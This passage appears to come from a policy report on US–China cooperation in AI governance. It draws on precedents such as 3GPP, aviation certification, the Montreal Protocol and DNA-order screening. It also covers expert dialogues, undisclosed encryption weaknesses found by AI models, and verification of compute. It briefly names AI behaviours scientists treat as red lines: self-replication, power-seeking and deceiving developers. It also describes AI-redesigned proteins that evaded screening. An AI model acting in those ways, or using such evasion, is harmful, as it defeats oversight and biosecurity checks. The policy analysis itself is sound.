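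The council's best-measured result concerns perfluorocompounds, powerful greenhouse gases that chip factories use. In 1999 its members promised to cut emissions of these gases to 10% below the 1995 level by 2010. According to the EPA, the American environmental regulator, Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers had used almost none of them in 1995, so the council measured their cuts from later years.

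By 2010 the semiconductor industry had cut emissions by 32%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). It then expected a further 30% cut relative to output by 2020 but achieved 22.9%, according to the European Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic*. No member paid a penalty for the shortfall. The industry now has the modest goal of raising its "reduction rate" from 82.6% in 2022 to 85% in 2030.

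Cooperation on subsidies has been harder. The council and the governments reviewed 42 national support programmes for chipmakers and began reviewing another 12 in 2023. The governments have planned no workshop on these programmes for 2026, and they disagree about what counts as a support programme.

The council has had no visible effect on export controls. In December 2024 the United States added more than 140 Chinese companies to its trade blacklist. The Chinese association replied that this violated the spirit of the council's charter and that Chinese industry should be cautious about buying American chips. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the Communist Party controls all such associations, so the statement probably also expressed the leadership's view.

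In its 2026 statement, the council said that government policies have in some cases worsened weaknesses in the supply chain, but it did not name export controls. Avoiding the main dispute has probably helped the council survive, and the Chinese association will host the next meeting in Shanghai in May 2027. A similar council for AI companies might agree on a format for incident reports, but it would be unlikely to change what the US government lets Nvidia sell.

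### One standard for every phone

Mobile phone standards come from 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organisations from the United States, Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Engineers from member companies submit technical proposals, and working groups try to agree on one solution. The finished specifications go to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for approval as a global standard.

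Ericsson of Sweden sells network equipment, Qualcomm of the United States sells phone chips, and Huawei sells both. One of the commercial reasons for all three to write a single standard is the size of the market. When China promoted its own third-generation standard in the 2000s, only one operator, China Mobile, used it on a large scale, and manufacturers had to make special phones for that network. As Bucknall and colleagues note, companies may want compatible products for reasons unrelated to politics.

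The second reason is patents. A company whose invention becomes part of the standard can collect royalties from other manufacturers, on terms that are supposed to be fair. Huawei holds more patents essential to 5G than any other company, according to *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, published in 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese companies together hold about a third of these patents.

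American sanctions disrupted this work in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist. Under American law, telling a blacklisted company about certain technology can count as an export, and engineers cannot write a standard without discussing technology. The American law firm Gesmer Updegrove says more than 400 standards bodies had to decide whether Huawei could still take part. American companies limited their participation or stayed away for fear of breaking the rules. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) argued that the ban was hurting American exporters and probably speeding up China's efforts to do without them.

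In June 2020 the department let American companies share some technology with Huawei for standards work. An analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post called this an admission that it was too late and too expensive for any country to develop its own 5G standard. But the exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates. In 2021 Nokia paused its technical work in the O-RAN Alliance, a newer group that writes specifications for mobile networks, apparently because three Chinese members were under other American restrictions (Light Reading's *O-RAN Alliance made safer for US firms in controversial new rules*). In 2022 the department extended the exemption to every blacklisted company, and to software and some encryption.

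The sanctions seem to have changed which companies had influence without splitting the standard. *Who steps into the void?* tracked the proposals of 67 other companies through 535 3GPP meetings. Influence moved towards companies with the technical ability to replace one of the separated sides and companies that could pass information between them.

Work on 6G is continuing in the same way. In Singapore in June 2026, 3GPP fixed the timetable for its first 6G release, according to Qualcomm (2026). That summer the United States and more than 20 other governments, but not China, launched a programme on 6G security. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) describes it as a policy forum that can shape what its members ask for, while 3GPP still writes the specifications.

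However, countries that share a technical standard can still close their markets to each other's products. The United States keeps Huawei's equipment out of its networks even though the equipment follows the same specifications as Ericsson's.

For AI, the American exemption may be more useful than the standard. The exemption applies when participants intend to publish the result. A similar rule could let engineers from OpenAI and Alibaba write a public test of whether an agent stays within its instructions, without worrying that talking to each other might be a crime. It would not help them compare secret test questions about pathogens, or give them the commercial motive to cooperate that Ericsson and Huawei have.

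### Aircraft that other countries must trust

An airliner is much less useful if foreign governments won't let it land. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness as long as the issuing country meets international minimum standards. The manufacturer's home authority does most of the examination of a new type of aircraft, and other authorities then check selected parts of the design instead of starting again. The United States signed agreements with China in 2005 and the EU in 2008 to simplify these checks, and the EU signed one with China in 2019.

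Countries also share what they learn from accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered may send experts. Under international rules, the purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

Many countries have confidential reporting for smaller mistakes. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have sent such reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. AI developers have no comparable protection for reporting a near miss to a government.

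Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that air passengers' risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from international cooperation.

Foreign authorities stopped trusting the first examination of the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the software.

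China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash. The European regulator followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to join a review of how it had certified the aircraft. Chinese officials therefore helped examine an American regulator's decision about Boeing, the largest US exporter, during a trade war between the two countries.

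Regulators were slower to recognize each other's approvals again. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020, the European regulator in January 2021 after its own review, and China in December 2021. Passenger flights on the aircraft in China did not resume until January 2023. Safety was a good reason for caution, but the long delay also suited the Chinese government, which was in dispute with Washington, and outsiders could not easily tell the two motives apart.

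Politics has affected aviation more openly since then. During the tariff dispute of 2025, China told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing aircraft, and the United States suspended exports of engine technology for China's new airliner, the C919. Both measures lasted only weeks. Accident investigation has weak points too. American experts helped investigate the crash of a China Eastern airliner that killed 132 people in March 2022, but three years later China had still not published a final report.

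The MAX case is directly relevant to proposals for countries to accept each other's AI evaluations. Such agreements save work only while each authority believes that the other has done its own examination of the product. A government that relies on a developer's tests, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, could lose other governments' confidence in a few days and take years to regain it.

### Chemicals with substitutes

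Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, had slowed its search for alternatives because CFCs were cheaper.

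DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers feared further rules at home that would not apply to their European competitors. DuPont also expected to have substitutes ready within about five years if regulation created a market for them. An international limit would therefore bind its rivals and help DuPont sell the more expensive substitutes.

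Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty first required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. Three features encouraged countries to join:

- members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and later stopped selling to them;
- developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits;
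- from 1991 a fund, financed by richer members, paid for developing countries' factories to switch to other chemicals.

China joined in 1991, after the other members had agreed to create the fund. Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty, and its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

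In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at an American government laboratory reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The producers had broken the rules for about five years before anyone proved it, even though the gas could be measured in the open air.

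The protocol is a weak precedent for a general slowdown in AI because DuPont could replace one product with another, while a frontier AI company has no safer product that does everything its next model would do. The protocol is a better precedent for banning a particular dangerous feature when developers can build a useful model without it. The protocol's trade penalties, like the FATF's lists, would put little pressure on the United States or China.

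The chip industry is an example of how companies behave once such a treaty exists. The World Semiconductor Council supports the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate, while asking governments to keep exempting uses chipmakers consider essential.

### Companies that check orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA by post. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus might do the same, so many suppliers compare each order with a database of harmful sequences and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, a specialist decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it.

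Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to do this in a common way. One was GenScript, which has large laboratories in Nanjing. BGI, a genetics company based in Shenzhen, joined later. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes. No treaty required the companies to cooperate, but they share an interest in avoiding an attack that would ruin the industry's reputation, and each can use the common protocol without showing competitors its customer list.

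The arrangement has several gaps. Suppliers outside the consortium may not check orders at all, which saves them money. No outside inspector regularly tests the members. Customers can assemble longer sequences from very short pieces of DNA, which suppliers often do not check. Some laboratories also own desktop machines that print DNA without any supplier seeing the order.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested the system with the FBI's approval. They ordered disguised fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The researchers deliberately tried to evade screening, so an unskilled buyer would probably have done worse. Still, the result shows that a supplier's promise to screen orders is little evidence of how well it screens them.

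AI has created another weakness. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that their DNA no longer resembled the entries in the databases. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. The researchers told the software makers before publishing, and updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Governments have been slow to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA by law. In 2024 the White House told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the rules. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

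Better screening would reduce one danger from AI without any agreement about models. It works whether a criminal got advice from a closed American model, an open-weight Chinese one or a textbook. An American and a Chinese supplier could also test each other with disguised orders without revealing anything about their countries' AI.

### The promise not to steal for profit

On 25 September 2015, President Obama and President Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The G20 adopted a similar promise two months later.

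American officials had prepared for the meeting by making threats. In 2014 prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, officials told newspapers they were ready to impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets. The sanctions would have hurt companies that had business abroad, whereas the hackers could avoid punishment by staying in China.

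Private companies supplied the best evidence of what followed the agreement. FireEye, an American security company, studied 262 intrusions between 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China. Intrusions fell by about 90% over two years, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

The 2014 charges and the threat of sanctions may have persuaded China to stop the hacking before its president signed anything. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which could have stopped officers from hacking for private customers. Some of the hacking may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it discovered, so a move to fewer and more skilful operations would look the same in its figures as compliance.

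The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said that attacks had fallen dramatically after the agreement but that China was now well outside its terms. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a campaign that broke into many companies' computer systems through the firms that managed them. China denied stealing commercial secrets. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less reason to expect a reward for restraint.

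The most cautious reading is that American pressure contributed to a real but temporary reduction, and that the 2015 agreement reflected this reduction more than it caused it. A promise not to steal AI model weights would be harder to keep. The 2015 agreement depended on separating commercial theft from spying for national security, and a frontier model has both commercial and security value. A government caught stealing one could claim that it wanted the model for defence.

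### Comparing the cases

| Case | Shared harm | Companies | Ease of checking | Penalty | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World Semiconductor Council** | Tariffs, fake chips, emissions | Large chipmakers, through six associations | Fairly easy for tariffs; emissions figures come from the industry | None | High for advanced chips, low for most of what members agree on |
| **3GPP** | Incompatible phones and networks | Hundreds, with a few leaders | Easy; engineers can test whether products connect | A product that does not work on the network | Moderate |
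| **Aviation safety** | Crashes and loss of public confidence | Few makers of large jets, many airlines | Moderate; authorities can examine the design and the wreckage | Loss of permission to fly | Moderate, especially for engines |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Damage to the ozone layer | Few large producers, many users | Moderate; stations can measure the gases, but finding the source takes years | Trade bans on outsiders | Low |
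| **DNA screening** | A deliberate or accidental epidemic | Dozens of members, with others outside | Moderate; testers can place disguised orders | Usually none | Low for the screening itself |
| **2015 cyber agreement** | Mainly American losses | Thousands of possible victims | Hard | Threat of sanctions and criminal charges | High |

Frontier AI has few large producers, like aviation and the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. But it is closer to cyber operations in its military value and in how hard it is to check, and the cyber agreement lasted the shortest time.

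These cases show that rivalry does not rule out cooperation. Chinese and American engineers wrote one standard together while their governments were in dispute over Huawei, and Chinese officials reviewed the 737 MAX during a trade war with the United States.

These six cases cannot show how often attempts at cooperation succeed. All six produced at least an agreement or a working organisation, while many proposals fail before they leave anything to study, so the selection makes cooperation look easier than it is. The cases also cannot show which condition matters most, because the favourable ones often occurred together. The Montreal Protocol had few producers, available substitutes, trade penalties and money for poorer countries, and there is no way to test whether it would have worked without one of them.

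Changes within a single case are better evidence because fewer other things change. American companies withdrew from some standards work when the law became unclear, and got an exemption once the US government recognized the harm. DuPont supported a limit on CFCs when it expected regulation at home and a market for substitutes. In both cases, people already understood the common interest but acted on it only after the rules or the profits changed.

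None of the six arrangements made a government give up a capability that it expected to decide a war. Nuclear arms control did limit such weapons, but governments owned them and private companies had little say. None of these cases is a precedent for a binding limit on frontier models, which would have to restrain a technology of similar military importance while private companies were still building and selling it.

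## What safety knowledge can rivals share without arming each other?

Sharing safety knowledge should be easier for governments than agreeing to limit frontier models, because it doesn't require them to give up any weapon. In the early 1960s the United States explained the basic design of its permissive action links to the Soviet Union. These are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that both countries gained from preventing an accidental explosion, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

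AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology it is meant to make safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. They use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions, which is useful for almost any purpose. Sharing safety tests can also reveal secrets, because a good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen contains experts' knowledge of which steps are difficult.

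### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues consider four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on AI safety:

- the work makes frontier models everywhere more capable;
- it helps the rival catch up or move ahead;
- it exposes other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid;
- it gives a dishonest partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

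They then rate four areas of research against these risks. "Protocols" are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a definition of an AI incident. "Verification" is research into how to confirm claims about a model or a data centre. "Infrastructure" is shared software or computing power for safety research. "Evaluations" are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | More capable models everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
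|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification suit rivals better than evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't advise against the other two.

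The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they leave out benefits, so a harmless but useless project would score well. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and officials in Beijing might see the risks differently. For example, they could see a protocol that looks harmless in Washington as an attempt to make American practice the world standard.

### Sharing a form or sharing a test

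American and Chinese testers could agree on a common form for reporting safety tests. They would record which version of the model they tested, how many attempts it had at each question, what tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. The form would not make any model more capable, and competent testers already know that these details matter. It would contain no secret test questions, and neither side would need access to the other's models. The main danger is that one country could write the form to favour its own companies, as governments and companies sometimes do with technical standards.

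A joint test of whether an unreleased American model could help someone make a pathogen would be much riskier. Testers have to make the model perform as well as it can, and the techniques they use can also improve it for other work. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and developers now build that instruction into some models. A Chinese tester who learned a new technique could use it at home. The tester could also learn from the questions which steps American biologists consider hardest, and a version of the model without safeguards would be valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse or copy it.

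Each country could instead test its own models with its own questions and exchange only the results. But even the results can be sensitive, because a government that reports a dangerous capability in a particular model also tells its rival which model is most worth stealing. It would be safer to agree on which dangers to test for and how capable a model must be before its developer has to add safeguards.

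### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Agreement on those points is more likely if the two countries already worry about the same things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. In April 2024 they collected laws, standards, government plans and company papers, most of them from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

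Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the danger or governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

| Agreement | Dangers | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users who lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
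| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; attacks by testers; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| **Weak** | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; legal liability; pilot projects |

The United States and China agree most strongly on topics that hardly anyone disputes. They often used similar words for different concerns about dangerous capabilities. In American documents, the concern was whether a model would make a biological or chemical weapon easier to build. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing to name a poison and still help a skilled chemist with the difficult steps. American documents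 also favoured outside auditors, while Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that could not do the audits themselves.

The American half of the comparison is now outdated. About 85% of its passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

More recent documents suggest that China has moved closer to sharing the American concern about extreme risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, notes that a Chinese standards committee now has a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10^26 operations, close to California's threshold. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, have also written a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release.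 These documents show that Chinese specialists recognise the dangers, but they do not show how many Chinese companies run the tests.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different topics for different groups:

- governments should discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals;
- standards bodies should work on the reliability of commercial products and leave national security out;
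- companies that are developing labels for AI-generated content should include Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them;
- unofficial dialogues should compare compute thresholds and registration systems, and discuss using AI to test AI.

Two governments can agree that every frontier model needs a test for biological dangers without showing each other the questions. The advice to governments therefore need not conflict with the finding that evaluations are among the riskier areas to share.

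### The scientists' channel

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI research more than those from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author.

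Open collaboration can also make AI more capable. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there published a way to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere could use the method.

The best-known meetings on extreme risks are the Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought leading Western and Chinese scientists together five times since October 2023. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, gives a useful account of them. At Ditchley Park in England, the scientists called for coordinated action on AI risks. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks,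 and deceiving its developers or regulators. They discussed deception in more detail in Shanghai in July 2025.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Private foundations fund the dialogue, which has met 12 times. Its most practical product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side. The glossary carries almost no risk by the criteria above, and it could prevent a misunderstanding in an official negotiation.

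In February 2025 Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which gives foreign scientists a clearer point of contact. Its members include institutes with direct ties to the government. These ties give their researchers more influence at home but make it harder for foreign colleagues to know whether they are hearing an independent opinion. On 10 March 2026, six months before the official dialogue began, the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates frontier models.

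### Have these talks changed policy?

There is little evidence that the dialogues have influenced policy. The China Focus essay itself concludes that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend the dialogues and those who advise Congress on competition with China mostly belong to separate professional circles. The American standards agency has no procedure for considering the glossary's definitions.

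The Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a policy success from expert dialogue, because the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had been discussing AI and security for five years by then. But the United States had already adopted that policy for its own weapons in 2022, so Biden could have made the promise without them. The official talks of 2026 have a clearer cause, the Mythos model.

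The influence of individuals is easier to trace. Jade Leung, for example, went from an Oxford research centre with many international contacts to OpenAI, and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. She took her knowledge and contacts with her, but that does not show that any particular dialogue changed British policy.

The Cold War offers a better-documented case. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons, proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three stations on Soviet territory. The scientists had given their governments a usable idea, but the two governments still could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

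Both 2025 papers have a lead author from the Safe AI Forum, which organises such dialogues and so has a stake in their usefulness. The stronger argument for the dialogues is that they are cheap and that officials may need the work done in them at short notice. For instance, the new incident channel still has no published definition of an incident.

### The encryption flaws of December 2026

Safety knowledge is much harder to share when it can also be used as a weapon, as a discovery about encryption shows. Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve without a secret key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

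The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and should also resist quantum computers.

Britain heard from Washington through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms either. Britain and the United States already had a secure way to exchange such information because both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, with Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

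The European Union has no equivalent arrangement with Washington. A European Commission spokesman said publicly that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). But European officials complained privately that they had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information, according to Politico reporting summarised in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europeans to get the important details late, which he called very problematic. There is no public sign that anyone briefed China.

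The case for withholding the methods is strong because they fail all four criteria described earlier. Sharing them would make every codebreaker more capable, help a rival's intelligence service, expose which systems were vulnerable and give criminals a tool. Bucknall and colleagues rated no area of cooperation above "moderate" risk in 2025, but a joint test of how well models break codes would now deserve a higher rating.

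The remedy, by contrast, is safe to share because anyone can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA called for a faster move to the new standards on 2 December, and eight large technology companies supported the call. But the announcement was confusing because Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on those standards two days earlier. Investors sold Bitcoin, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

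Other governments also have to take a warning without details on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems by the middle of 2027, while Britain and the EU are still aiming for the end of 2030 for their most important systems. The official dates may not be too late, because a company can change its software faster than a country can replace the equipment in its power stations. But European officials cannot judge for themselves whether 2030 is soon enough without knowing which algorithms to replace first.

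China has more reason for suspicion, because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes. It could use the weaknesses against Chinese systems until China replaced those systems. The NSA has previously kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use, exploiting it for years until someone stole and published the tool it used. In 2017 criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

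In one Chinese response, Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* argues that China needs its own leading models because otherwise the timing of its system repairs depends on foreign ones. It reports that Chinese researchers who ask foreign models about security can lose their accounts. These restrictions hinder attackers, but they also give China another reason to build a model that can find the same weaknesses.

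Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and the best Chinese developers are only months behind them. The NSA reportedly asked both companies to suspend this research (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). They appear to be continuing, since they argued in a statement that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, Washington gains little by keeping the names of the algorithms from European cyber agencies for long, though it still has good reason to protect the methods.

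### Two days to tell the state

Anthropic and OpenAI apparently chose to tell their government first, whereas Chinese companies often have no choice. Since September 2021 a Chinese regulation has required makers of software and network equipment to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Anyone who finds an unpublished flaw may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not tell other foreign organisations or individuals. Publishing the details before a fix is ready requires official approval.

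The regulation encourages, but does not require, people who find flaws in someone else's product to report them to the ministry. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies use to record what their software does, and Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains it. But the ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

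The rule helps Chinese officials protect their own networks, but it may also give their hackers flaws to exploit. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's system passes flaws to organisations that work with China's main civilian intelligence service. If a company reports a flaw on day 2 and releases a repair on day 30, an intelligence agency that sees the report has four weeks to use the flaw before its targets can install the repair.

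The United States has no comparable general duty for companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a 24-hour reporting deadline, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. The US government decides case by case whether to disclose flaws it knows about or keep them for spying, and most of those decisions are secret. Neither Washington nor Beijing can therefore assume that the other will use a reported flaw only for defence.

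These rules limit what joint safety work can cover. If a Chinese researcher found a flaw in Windows during a joint test with a team from Stanford, the researcher could tell Microsoft but not the Stanford team. Rivals would do better to report each flaw to the company that can fix it, and to share the details with each other only after the company has released the fix.

That procedure does not work for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, because no single company can repair it and replacing the old algorithms takes years. Telling only one government would give its spies an advantage during those years, and publishing the method of attack would give that advantage to every country's spies. The least dangerous course is to tell every country at once which algorithms to replace, and to keep the method secret until most of them have done so. Even the names of the algorithms would hint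 to codebreakers where to look, so the warning should come only when replacements are ready to install.

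## Could anyone check that an agreement was being kept?

A government could probably detect a rival's largest training runs, because each needs hundreds of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city. It would be much harder to rule out smaller secret runs or to confirm that a finished model is safe. Both would require access to data centres and companies that the United States and China have not offered each other.

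*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is training a forbidden model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

### The size of a frontier training run

Suppose an agreement requires outside safety tests for any model whose training takes 10^27 operations or more, ten times California's threshold. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21, so the run needs

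10^27 / (3.456 × 10^21) ≈ 290,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, these chips draw about 400 megawatts, roughly as much as 330,000 American households.

The H100 dates from 2022. A chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation does about two and a half times as much work and needs about 2 kilowatts, so the same run would still take around 116,000 chips and 230 megawatts.

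The run could also be short, since Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could finish it in about 19 days. An inspector who visited every three months might arrive after the training was over, so the data centre would have to keep records that its owner could not alter. Late discovery also increases the gain from cheating, as in the repeated games described earlier.

### Declaring the chips

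Each country would start by listing its large data centres and the chips in them. No international register of this kind exists. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the closest thing is an American rule that requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year to BIS, the US export control agency.

Tracking new chips would be the easier part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. China would also have to allow inspections of the factories that make Huawei's chips.

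Chips already in use are harder to trace. Using public sources, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for three runs like the one above, though these are probably scattered among many owners.

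China would have a reason to hide smuggled chips, because declaring them would expose the people who supplied them. But hiding them would break the agreement from the first day. An amnesty for chips bought before the agreement would remove that reason to hide them.

### Checking the list from outside

Satellites can already confirm much of such a list without the other country's permission. Large data centres have unusual cooling equipment for buildings of their size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four below that. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. The example run would use 400 megawatts, 40 times as much as the smallest site the program could reliably find.

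The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But sites soon become hard to recognise as they get smaller. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Electricity records can help reveal a hidden data centre, because data centres use power steadily day and night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a few American mines use up to 500 megawatts, so a cheat could disguise a data centre as one of these. The local power company would also have to share its records. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government trying hard could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

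A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away, allowing for the journey in both directions. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version. A bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed a committee of the House of Representatives in March 2026.

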